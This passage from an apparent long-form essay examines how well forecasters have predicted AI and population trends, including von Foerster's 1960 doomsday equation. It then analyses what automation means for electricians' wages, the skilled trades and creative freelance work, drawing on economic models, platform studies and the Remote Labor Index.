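Forecasters with excellent records have also underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on the risks of the coming century for subject experts and "superforecasters", people who have done unusually well on short-range questions. It later checked the answers that had come due. The superforecasters had given about a 2 percent chance, and the experts about 9 percent, that by 2025 an AI would perform at gold-medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. An AI did so in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated AI's improvement on several standard tests.

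Events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen, so one surprise is weak evidence of a bad forecast. Several surprises in the same direction suggest that the forecasters misjudged how fast the field was moving. Superforecasters do well partly by assuming that things will go on roughly as before. That assumption works well in politics but leads to large errors when the thing they are forecasting grows tenfold in a year.

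### Doomsday, Friday the 13th

The opposite habit is to find a curve that fits and follow it wherever it goes. In November 1960 the journal *Science* published a paper that did this with world population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of the number of people alive at various dates since the time of Christ, and found that one formula fitted them with a typical error of about 7 percent:

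N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the population and t is the year. N becomes infinite at t = 2026.87, which is Friday, November 13, 2026. Yakovenko (2025) points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that November 13 was also von Foerster's birthday. Naming the day was a joke, since the fit had a margin of error of five and a half years.

Biologists usually expect competition to slow a population's growth, producing an S-curve. Von Foerster's team based its formula on the argument that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can talk to each other and cooperate. A larger population forms a stronger coalition against nature, so its growth rate rises as it grows. The result is hyperbolic growth, which Kurzweil rejected as a model for knowledge. The team expected technology to always keep people fed, and predicted that our great-great-grandchildren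 would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

Newspapers around the world covered the story, according to *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026). The forecast held up well for three decades. The next table compares the formula's figures with United Nations estimates of what happened.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
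| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion |

"World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", a 1987 note in *Science* by the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby, reported that there were more people than the formula predicted. The formula was more accurate than many professional demographers in the 1970s and 1980s, and the population fell behind it only from about 1993, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). Somebody who used it in 1960 to plan for 1990 would have been off by 6 percent, but a plan for 2020 would have assumed more than three times the actual population.

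The trend began to break almost as soon as the paper came out. UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) reports that the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen puts the peak of the population growth rate in the early 1960s. The slowdown was hard to see in total numbers for a generation, because the many children already born grew up and had children of their own. The formula needed the growth rate to rise from about 1.5 percent a year in 1960 to 14 percent in 2020, but the actual rate peaked at a little over 2 percent and is now below 1.

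Some critics saw early that the formula did not account for biological limits on childbearing. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of the population. For the population to grow by 14 percent a year, each of them would have to give birth about every 21 months, even if nobody died. By the start of 2025, the growth rate given by the formula would have required each of them to give birth twice a year.

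The population stopped following the curve long before it reached that limit, because people chose to have fewer children. UA.News adds that von Foerster did not foresee longer lives and the steep fall in child deaths. On their own, those changes should have made the population larger, but parents who expect their children to survive tend to have fewer of them. More schooling, city life and contraception also lowered birth rates. So the feedback loop the paper described, in which more people led to better technology and better technology led to more people, weakened and then partly reversed. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, puts the population at about 8.3 billion and notes that demographers in dozens of countries now worry about too few births.

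How much of this von Foerster expected is disputed. According to the paper's subtitle, population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown", and the last pages contain a proposal for a "peoplo-stat", a way to hold the population level by cutting the birth rate to about half. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Rocha, who knew von Foerster and discussed the paper with him, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (2026) that it was tongue-in-cheek, and that its larger point was that past data can't predict a system whose members adapt. He seems right that the date was tongue-in-cheek but perhaps a little generous about the rest, since the paper also includes the boast that its evidence is enough to predict doomsday to within about ten years.

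The paper calculates that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This claim resembles an argument for trusting Kurzweil's curves. The increasing accuracy seemed to confirm the formula, but it showed only that the old pattern had continued up to 1960 and gave no sign that it was about to stop.

Yakovenko has refitted the data with figures up to 2023. He finds that growth was hyperbolic only from about 1700 to 2000, and that the curve for those years reaches infinity in 2030. Since 2000 the population has grown more slowly than that curve, so he predicts a peak in 2030 instead, at about 8.2 billion. The World Bank figures he uses are a little lower than the UN's, but even by those figures the population is already very close to his peak. The UN expects growth to continue into the 2080s and to reach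 more than 10 billion, so one of these forecasts will be clearly wrong within a few years.

### Other futurists, and what a score means

A few researchers have studied many forecasts at once. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine*, a summary of a study he had asked the consultancy Arb Research to do. Arb scored several hundred predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, many of them made decades ahead. Of those clear enough to judge, Asimov and Clarke got a little under half right and Heinlein about a third.

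Dan Luu, a programmer who writes about technology, thought the scoring was too lenient, and forecasters did much worse in his own review. In *futurist predictions* (2022), he rates the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent accurate, judges the predictions of John Naisbitt, author of the bestseller *Megatrends*, too vague to score, and puts Kurzweil far below the 86 percent that Kurzweil claims for himself.

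Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan the best score, 100 percent. Caplan earned it mostly by making very conservative predictions and taking the other side of other people's bad bets. That takes some skill, but it shows why a percentage alone can't rank forecasters. Someone who predicts only what everybody considers 95 percent likely will nearly always be right but tell nobody anything, while someone who is right a quarter of the time about things others consider 5 percent likely knows something valuable. To tell them apart, a grader needs to know how likely each prediction seemed when it was made. That is very hard to reconstruct after twenty years, when much of what Kurzweil foresaw looks obvious because it happened.

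Luu also admired the early leaders of Microsoft for their remarkable sense of which technologies would matter, though their predictions were too vague about dates to score. He credits their deep knowledge of the field and their many discussions with others who knew it well. Their record suggests that someone can foresee the general direction of one industry over the next few decades without knowing when anything will arrive. That may be enough for planning if the timing is flexible.

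The long-range records also provide less evidence than their length suggests. If the 105 statements about 2019 were independent of one another, the volunteers' figure of 24 percent would have a statistical margin of about 8 points either way. But several depend on convincing virtual reality, and they failed together when it didn't arrive. If the list amounts to ten independent predictions, the margin is closer to 27 points, too wide to separate a poor forecaster from a rather good one. The list also comes from only one man. Two results, 42 percent right at ten years and 24 percent at twenty, are too few to show the shape of the decline, so they don't justify extending a straight line to 6 percent at thirty.

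Few forecasts that look more than twenty years ahead are worded clearly enough to score. Many of those come from science-fiction writers, and the rest tend to be remembered because they were spectacularly right or, like von Foerster's, spectacularly wrong. The easiest to check predict totals, such as population or how much computing $1,000 will buy. Even among these, Kurzweil's 2001 projection of computing per $1,000 was about a thousand times too high by 2025.

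On January 1, 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions, which he has publicly graded since. In his *predictions scorecard*, he predicts that something will happen by a certain date, no earlier than a certain date, or not in his lifetime, which he takes to mean not before the end of 2049. Some predictions have both an earliest and a latest date. Anyone can grade the list without asking Brooks what he meant, but the final results for his longest-range predictions won't be known until 2050.

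## What accelerating automation would do to wages and the skilled trades

An eighteen-year-old choosing a career has to guess what machines will do to wages before knowing which forecasts are right. Economists can say a fair amount about this without predicting a date for the singularity.

### One electrician's week

Economists who study automation treat a job as a set of tasks. A worker who hands some of them to a machine can spend more time on the others, and may earn more. Once a machine can do all of them, the cost of the machine limits what the worker can charge.

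In a hypothetical example, an electrician spends five hours on wiring and three on quotes, orders and paperwork for each job, so she completes five jobs in a 40-hour week. Software then takes over the office work for $20 a job, and she completes eight. Later, a robot can do the whole job.

| Situation | Jobs a week | Price per job | Her weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 5 | $500 | $2,500 |
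| Software does the office work | 8 | $500 | $3,840 |
| The same, after prices fall by a third | 8 | $332.50 | $2,500 |
| A robot does the whole job for $150 | 8 | $150 | $1,040 |
| The robot's price halves | 8 | $75 | $440 |

The software takes over three-eighths of the electrician's hours and raises her pay by more than half. But if every electrician uses it, together they can do 60 percent more work, and prices will fall until customers want that much. In the third row, her pay is back to its original level. If prices drop further, she is worse off than before the software existed, and some electricians will leave the trade. In the last two rows, she still has work because she can match the robot's price, but she can't charge more than the robot costs.

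The Stanford economist Chad Jones compares radiologists with Uber drivers in his lecture slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026). In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because they do much besides reading scans. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers because a self-driving car takes over the whole job.

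Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, offer a theory of why automation can benefit workers such as electricians. Workers have a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over some tasks, they spend more time on the rest and do them better. They conclude that measures of exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up, overstate job losses when the tasks depend on one another.

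The effect on wages also depends on which tasks the machine takes. According to MIT Sloan, David Autor and Neil Thompson found that automation sometimes concentrates people's work on the hardest tasks, and their pay then rises. In Agglomerations' *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Joshua Gans explains that when automation removes the hard part instead, employment can grow while wages fall, because more people can do what is left. An electrician's skill stays as scarce as before if software does her invoices, but it would become less scarce if software could find the fault from a phone picture and tell a beginner which wire to replace.

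Wages can also rise while workers' share of output shrinks. If that share falls from 60 to 50 percent while output per worker grows by 30 percent, the average wage rises by about 8 percent. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) prove that in a competitive economy wages are highest at a particular workers' share, which depends only on how much capital each worker has. When workers' share is above that level, more automation lowers the share but raises wages, and when it is below, more automation lowers both.

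### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same idea to the whole economy. They assume that more of one task can't easily make up for too little of another. For example, writing more code won't wire a house. They call the resulting bottlenecks "weak links".

Suppose machines did some part of today's work without limit and for nothing. If that part accounts for a share s of the economy, total output would grow by a factor of

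(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one task can replace another. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. The other columns show how much depends on that choice.

| Work that machines do without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of the economy | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Half of all paid work, a third of the economy | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
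| 95% of everything | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The middle row represents AI that does all mental work. The reported gain is 18 percent, and the formula gives 19. The gain is this small, even with an unlimited supply of mental work, because the calculation assumes that the other two-thirds of the economy stays exactly as it is.

Weak links limit growth but benefit the people who supply them. If people always had to do 5 percent of tasks, machines would eventually make everything else so plentiful that it earned almost nothing, and nearly all income would go to people. Jones and Tonetti list a few kinds of work that people seem likely to do for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building.

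The paper's simulations add a feedback loop in which automation produces new ideas and those ideas allow more automation. If AI continues past patterns, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would have been at a constant growth rate. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, annual growth is close to 10 percent by 2040. In that scenario, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential work always needs people, which is a sign that the model breaks down there. Jones's slides from about a month later raise the 2040 growth figure to 13 percent.

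These forecasts rest on shaky data. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT how quickly American firms had automated work since 1950, which they describe as a heroic measurement. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, the blogger Bayesian Investor accepts much of Jones's framework but expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, because weak links would stop mattering once general-purpose robots arrived. The two agree on what would happen if robots could rewire old buildings but disagree about when robots will be able to do so.

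### When machines can do all the work

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) considers what happens once Jones and Tonetti's weak links are gone. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, assumes that computers can do every kind of work given enough computing power, using machinery for physical work. He also assumes that computing power keeps growing without limit.

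He divides work into bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which is pleasant to have but not needed for growth. Bottleneck work includes producing energy and feeding and sheltering people, while supplementary work includes crafts, hospitality and design. He proves that machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work may stay with people because nobody bothers to automate it. Keeping houses standing, warm and supplied with power looks like bottleneck work, so his theory implies that machines would eventually do the work of the building trades.

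After that, computing power and people add up instead of multiplying each other. When machines can do everything, total output is

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the world's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace everybody who works, and A is what a unit of computing produces. A worker earns A times the computing needed to replace them. That is the robot's $150 price again, applied to everybody.

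Wages therefore stop growing with the economy, and workers' share of income falls toward zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain does between 10^16 and 10^18 calculations a second and that all the world's computers can do about 10^21. If replacing a person took 10^16, matching eight billion people would take 8 × 10^25, or about 16 doublings of computing power. Seven more doublings would push people's share of income below 1 percent. With Kurzweil's latest estimate for the brain, 10^14, computers would reach both thresholds six or seven doublings sooner.

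Workers could still live well on a tiny share of a huge economy. Restrepo argues that total wages would be no lower than before automation, because workers could always leave together and produce things the old way, so employers would have to pay them at least what they would earn by doing that. The argument covers only the total, so a driver's wages could fall while a surgeon's rise. It also depends on nothing else being scarce. Workers who left would need land and energy, and would have to bid against the machines' owners for them. Restrepo thinks AI would help expand the supply of both, which is plausible for energy but harder to believe for land in cities.

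He is too pessimistic about long-run wages. When he assumes that machines also do scientific research, his equations imply that wages rise with technology, though more slowly than output. If computing grew by 30 percent a year and ideas got harder to find at a rate economists consider realistic, output would grow by about 40 percent a year and wages by 10 percent.

Moravec's paradox is the observation that many things any child can do, like picking up a toy, are harder for machines than things most adults find difficult. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) draws a conclusion from this that favors manual workers. If physical tasks cost much more to automate than mental ones, people can keep a share of income however much computing grows. But in Restrepo's framework, a high cost isn't enough. An electrician's pay would be high but fixed, so her share of income would shrink as the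 economy grew. She would keep her share only if machines could never do some essential part of her work at any price.

The path to full automation matters as much for wages as the end point. If computing power is scarce, firms automate work gradually and wages change smoothly. If computing power is plentiful but firms lack the methods to automate some work, each breakthrough affects a whole group of workers at once. In the meantime, people whose work machines can't yet do earn large premiums because they are scarce, and they lose those premiums suddenly when the last of their tasks is automated.

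### Kurzweil on jobs

In "The Future of Jobs: Good or Bad?", a chapter of his 2024 book, Kurzweil predicts a mostly good future for jobs after a difficult transition. According to a Cato Institute review of the book, he starts from a 2023 study by the consultancy McKinsey, which found that people in developed economies spend 63 percent of their working time on tasks that existing technology could automate. He thinks half of this work could be automated by 2030 if firms adopt AI quickly, whereas McKinsey expected that to take until 2045.

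Kurzweil expects new kinds of work to replace much of what disappears, and has long argued this from history. In an interview with Fortune (2017), he imagined telling Americans in 1900 that farm work would shrink from 38 percent of jobs to 2 percent by 2015, and factory work from 25 percent to 9. If they had asked what the new jobs would be, he would have had to say that nobody had invented them yet.

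That is a fair reply to people who think no new jobs will come because they can't name any. It is less reassuring about how fast the change could happen. Farming's share of jobs fell 36 percentage points over 115 years, slowly enough that much of the change came from farmers retiring and their children doing something else. Automating half of McKinsey's 63 percent between 2023 and 2030 would mean about 4.5 points a year, more than ten times as fast. It would also make output per hour grow faster, which hasn't happened. The history also doesn't cover the case Restrepo describes, in which machines can do any work, including the new jobs.

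Kurzweil relies on a stronger safety net, funded by the wealth that AI creates, to support people who can't retrain. At a TED conference reported in Axios' *Ray Kurzweil* (2018), he predicted that a universal basic income would arrive in the 2030s and that people would "live very well on that," but in a 2024 interview he said the payments would start in the 2030s and wouldn't be adequate at first. He can't derive this forecast from his curves, because legislators set benefits. He admits that an income doesn't replace the purpose people find in work, and in Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity* he calls purpose the main struggle of an age of abundance. David Honigmann, reviewing the book for the *Spectator*, complained that it dismisses the effect on jobs, which is easy to do if you take a long enough view.

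Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) reports that Kurzweil expects 3D printing to end housing shortages by the late 2020s. Companies have printed houses, including a development of about a hundred in Texas, but the printers mainly make the walls, and people still install the roof, pipes and wiring. The National Association of Home Builders found in 2024 that framing accounted for about 17 percent of the cost of building a typical American house. Even if a printer made the whole frame for free, more than four-fifths of the building cost would remain, not counting the land.

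### How the trades became the safe jobs

Forecasters used to rank manual workers among those machines were most likely to replace. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford studied about 700 occupations and predicted, according to The New York Review of Books, that machines could take nearly half of American jobs within twenty years. With other researchers, they judged by hand whether machines could do each of 70 occupations, then trained a program to extend those judgments to the rest. They gave carpenters a 72 percent chance of automation, plumbers 35 percent and electricians 15 percent.

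Ten years later, Tyna Eloundou and her colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, asked which tasks a language model could help people finish in half the time or less without loss of quality. About four-fifths of American workers had jobs in which at least a tenth of the tasks qualified. The few occupations with no exposed tasks included cement masons and power-line installers. In 2025 Microsoft researchers used 200,000 conversations with the company's chatbot to rank jobs by how useful it was for them, and the result was nearly the reverse of the old ranking.

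| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's chance of automation | Microsoft's ranking of where AI is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Cement masons | 94% | Among the lowest 40 |
| Roofers | 90% | Among the lowest 40 |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% | First |
| Writers and authors | 4% | Among the top five |

In 2013, Frey and Osborne, like most people, expected robots to master routine physical work before software mastered language. The reverse happened, which is a reason to be cautious about the new rankings of which jobs are most exposed to automation. They could turn out to be just as wrong.

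The newer studies also can't show that the trades are safe, because they measure exposure to chatbots and similar software, which can't pour concrete. They show that the AI of the past few years doesn't threaten roofers, but they don't cover robots. Even for office jobs, exposure has been a poor guide to job losses so far. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes two studies in which job advertisements fell more in exposed occupations, but the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and matched the rise in interest rates better.

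The argument that the skilled trades are hard to automate rests on how much the work varies. A factory robot handles the same part in the same position thousands of times. A plumber in an old house may not know where the pipe runs until she has opened the wall, and then has to work by touch in a space that wasn't built for it. Mistakes can also be dangerous, since bad wiring can start a fire years later.

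Regulation also protects the skilled trades. Most US states license electricians, inspectors check their work, and someone has to be liable when it goes wrong. These barriers would delay capable robots but not keep them out permanently, because legislators can change licensing laws and manufacturers can buy insurance. Driverless taxis had to overcome similar barriers.

Cost may protect the trades for longer. A robot that costs $100,000 and lasts five years costs $10 an hour if it works 2,000 hours a year, as it might in a factory. If it works only 500 hours a year because it spends most of its time in a van between small jobs, it costs $40 an hour, more than the typical American electrician earns. Robots will probably work on large, repetitive building sites well before they do small jobs in old houses.

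Builders can also automate work that is hard for robots to do on site by moving it elsewhere. A robot that can't frame a house on a muddy lot may be able to build the walls in a factory, and trucks can then deliver them finished. Carpenters who frame new houses are more exposed to this than carpenters who repair old ones.

### What the trades pay now

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes figures for each trade. These are for the United States, with pay as of May 2024.

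| Occupation | Jobs in 2024 | Median yearly pay | Projected job growth, 2024–34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | 819,000 | $62,350 | 9% |
| Plumbers and pipefitters | 505,000 | $62,970 | 4% |
| Carpenters | 959,000 | $59,310 | 4% |
| All occupations | 170 million | $49,500 | 3% |

Electricians earn about a quarter more than the typical worker. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects their numbers to grow three times as fast as total employment, though still by less than 1 percent a year. Most of the 81,000 openings it expects each year would come from electricians who retire or change jobs.

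AI is adding to the demand for skilled tradespeople because data centers need a lot of wiring and cooling. The Census Bureau estimates that American spending on building them reached an annual rate of about $40 billion in June 2025, up 28 percent in a year. It has probably grown a lot since, along with technology firms' total investment. At Davos in January 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that people who build chip plants and data centers could earn six-figure salaries. Huang has a financial interest in this construction because Nvidia sells chips for data centers, but contractors have also complained of worker shortages.

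The boom is narrower than it sounds, since the $40 billion was about 2 percent of all American construction spending at the time. Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade group, estimated in January 2026 that the industry needed 349,000 extra workers that year, down from 439,000 for 2025. An electrician near a new data center may be turning down jobs while a carpenter who builds houses in another state is looking for work.

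### Robots, and what driverless taxis suggest about them

Building sites already use robots that each do a single task. Hilti sells a machine that drills holes in ceilings from a digital plan, and other firms make robots that finish drywall. Each needs a person to set it up and do the rest of the work, so for now they resemble the software in the electrician's second row.

Humanoid robots are meant to do the rest. During 2025, a robot made by Figure did the highly repetitive job of loading sheet-metal parts on a BMW production line in South Carolina. That October, 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 household robot. A 1X employee can steer Neo remotely through chores it can't do on its own. Neither robot is close to being able to diagnose a leak behind a tiled wall.

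Driverless taxis are further along, and they show how long the last part of automation can take. Jones points out that driverless cars finished a desert race organized by the American military's research agency more than 20 years ago, in 2005. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, now gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than with comparable human drivers.

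On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, though its cars kept running on city streets. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one of them without a fix, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). The cars had trouble where the road layout had changed, and building sites change every day.

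Growth can speed up after a slow start, however. Waymo gave about 50,000 rides a week in May 2024, and its service has grown at least tenfold in the two and a half years since, doubling about every nine months. Uber's customers took more than 200 million trips a week worldwide in 2024. If Waymo kept doubling at the same rate, it would match that in six or seven years. It may well slow down before then, since each new city takes time, but a driver who judged by the technology's first 15 years would have expected too little growth in the next ten.

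A trade could follow a similar path, with robots remaining a curiosity for a long time and then spreading everywhere within a few years. The change would probably start later and move more slowly than with taxis, because electricians do hundreds of different tasks in unmapped places, while a taxi repeats one task on mapped streets.

### "Learn a trade" as advice

People who worry about AI often tell the young to learn a trade. That is good advice for someone who follows it while few others do, but if office jobs disappear, many people will follow it.

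About 18 million Americans do office and administrative work. If 2 percent of them, or 360,000 people, became electricians, the trade would grow by 44 percent. If customers bought 1 percent more electrical work for every 1 percent drop in electricians' pay, pay would have to fall by about 30 percent for everyone in the trade to find work. Apprenticeships of four or five years and licensing exams would slow the newcomers down, which existing electricians would welcome. AI that coaches beginners would help newcomers enter the trade faster.

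Automation can also hurt the trades without replacing any tradespeople, by reducing their customers' incomes. A laid-off accountant, for example, puts off remodeling the bathroom. Owners of AI companies would have more to spend, but each needs only a few bathrooms. Construction is volatile even without AI. American construction employment fell from 7.7 million in 2006 to 5.4 million in early 2011, after the housing bubble burst. A collapse in data-center spending would hurt electricians most.

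Someone who is 18 now would finish an apprenticeship around 2031, turn 37 in 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity, and reach 65 in 2073. Jones and Tonetti's "several decades" for rewiring old buildings would cover perhaps the first half of that career, and they offer the figure in passing, without evidence.

Even so, a trade is a better choice than most if the future is short. Apprentices earn wages while they train, whereas students give up several years of pay and often borrow. An electrician whose work lasted only until 2041 would have had ten good years and lost little by choosing the trade. There is also less reason to delay an apprenticeship than the costly training course discussed earlier, because the option value of waiting depends on how much one could lose.

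The specific kind of work matters more than whether it is called a trade. Repair work in old buildings looks safer than new construction, and licensed work looks safer than unlicensed work. If Restrepo is right about jagged transitions, electricians may earn more than ever just before robots can replace them. They would do well to save much of that extra income, because it could disappear within a year or two.

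## What accelerating automation would do to creative work

Forecasters such as Frey and Osborne long expected machines to take over creative work last, partly because they thought originality would be hard to program. Three tools undermined that expectation in 2022. OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which turns written descriptions into pictures, in April. Its rival Midjourney followed in July, and ChatGPT came out on November 30. Anyone could now get a usable logo or blog post in about a minute, and economists could use the release dates to measure what happened to the people who used to make them.

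### When a first draft costs almost nothing

Copies of songs, pictures and texts have been cheap for decades, but somebody still had to make the original. AI generators make originals cheap too, so output can grow enormously while the time people spend reading, watching and listening hardly changes. If the number of songs rises tenfold and total listening stays the same, the average song gets a tenth as much listening. Listeners favor songs that other people know, so most new songs get almost no audience and a few still get a huge one.

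The price of routine commissioned work falls first, because the buyer doesn't care who made it. Suppose a shop needs 200 product descriptions. A freelancer who writes two an hour at $30 an hour charges $3,000. If an employee also paid $30 an hour can check 20 AI drafts an hour, the shop can do the job itself for about $300, and the freelancer can't charge much more than that. She can use AI too, but she would need ten times as many orders to fill the same hours.

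Someone who wants a particular novelist's next book won't accept a cheaper one by somebody else. Live performance is also hard to replace. The economist William Baumol pointed out in the 1960s that four players still need as long to perform a Beethoven string quartet as they did in Beethoven's day, so tickets become more expensive relative to factory goods, which keep getting cheaper to make. Buyers sometimes pay for trust as well. A drug company wants a translator who will answer for a mistake in a dosage leaflet, though it may soon want that person only to check and sign a machine's translation.

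### What happened on freelance platforms

Freelancing websites show the effects of automation early, because clients buy one logo or article at a time and can stop immediately. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024) uses about 1.4 million job posts from a leading site, collected between July 2021 and July 2023. It compares two groups of jobs: work that generative AI does well, and data entry, video and audio services, which the researchers expected AI to affect less. The comparison assumes that demand for both groups would have moved in parallel without AI.

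Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, job posts for writing had fallen 30 percent relative to the comparison group. After the image generators came out, posts for graphic design fell 18 percent and 3D modeling 16 percent by the same measure. Posts fell further for the kinds of work that people often searched for on Google together with "ChatGPT", which makes a general slump a less likely explanation. The economists left out translation because tools like Google Translate had already changed it.

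Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, tracked about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork, rather than job posts, from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT was released, writers and editors got 2 percent fewer jobs a month than freelancers in less affected fields, and earned 5.2 percent less. Designers and artists lost almost as much after image generators came out. The average freelancer in the sample made about $200 a month on the site, so a 5.2 percent loss is about $10 a month. Good reviews and high rates didn't protect freelancers, and the best ones may have lost more than the rest.

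The studies measure different things, which helps explain why one found a 30 percent loss and the other 2 percent. As few as a quarter of the posts that Demirci's team collected led to a hire, so a lot of posts can disappear without anyone losing work. Hui's team had only five months of data after ChatGPT's release and couldn't see freelancers who had closed their accounts. The loss to working writers by mid-2023 was probably in between.

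Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers until March 2026. Translators, the group most exposed to language models, won 7.0 percent fewer contracts after ChatGPT's release than they would have if their field had kept pace with unexposed ones. The gap widened to 9.6 percent in the last four quarters. The exposure scores cover only language models, so they treat audio and music production as unexposed, although AI can now generate songs. If AI has also reduced work for audio and music freelancers, the real loss to translators is larger than the measured one.

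For each quarter, Siddiq and Zhang also built a model that used freelancers' profiles and hourly rates to predict how many contracts they would win. In the most exposed fields, skills, credentials and reviews became about 8 percent less important to the prediction, and price about 1 percent more important. Clients who believe AI evens out quality have less reason to pay for experience.

The newest figures come from OpenAI and Upwork. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) sorted more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations into Upwork's categories and compared them with what clients were hiring people to do. The table shows five creative categories.

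| Category | Share of ChatGPT conversations | Share of Upwork posts, first half of 2025 | Share of Upwork posts, first half of 2026 | Change in Upwork share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video and animation | 1.0% | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 2.3% | 10.61% | 10.47% | −1% |
| Art and illustration | 5.9% | 1.24% | 1.10% | −11% |
| Professional and business writing | 10.2% | 0.51% | 0.41% | −20% |
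| Content writing | 14.5% | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% |

In these categories, the more often people ask ChatGPT for a type of work, the more its share of freelance jobs has fallen. The pattern is weaker across the whole site, where 43 of 63 categories fit it. One exception is customer service, which is common in ChatGPT conversations but still gained share. Because the total number of jobs also changed, a category that gained share didn't necessarily gain jobs.

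Freelancers use the same tools as the clients who might replace them. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of freelancers in Bangladesh, calls this an "adoption bind". It cites an experiment in which ChatGPT cut the time professionals spent on writing tasks by 40 percent and raised the quality by 18 percent. A writer who needs 40 percent less time per article can finish two-thirds more articles in a week. If clients don't order more articles, two-fifths of the writers' hours become unnecessary.

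Surveys of creative workers show bigger losses, but their respondents are self-selected. The Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, illustrators and translators, surveyed its members in January 2024, and 787 of about 12,000 replied. Among those who replied, 36 percent of translators and 26 percent of illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI. People who had lost work were probably more likely to reply. If translators replied at the same rate as other members, and none of those who didn't reply had lost work, only about 2 percent of the translators would have lost work.

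The same month, GEMA and SACEM, which collect royalties for songwriters and composers in Germany and France, published a survey of more than 15,000 members. Of those who replied, 71 percent feared that AI would leave music creators unable to make a living from their work. The survey was large, but it measured fear, and both surveys are too old to show the effect of the models released since.

### The Remote Labor Index

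Platform studies measure what clients do, but Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI directly in *Remote Labor Index* by giving AI agents real freelance projects. They collected 240 projects by buying finished work from freelancers, along with the clients' instructions and files. The largest categories include video, graphic design, audio, game development and architecture. The median project had cost $200 and taken a professional 11.5 hours, and the total cost was about $144,000.

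An agent gets the same instructions and files the freelancer got. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, successfully completed 2.5 percent of the projects. It earned $1,720 of the $144,000, or 1.2 percent, so it succeeded mostly on cheaper projects. Agents handed in corrupted files, drawings that looked like a child's, and an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The few successes were mostly creative work, including logos, advertisements and sound effects for a retro video game.

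In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic's previous Fable model had passed 17.9 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8 percent.

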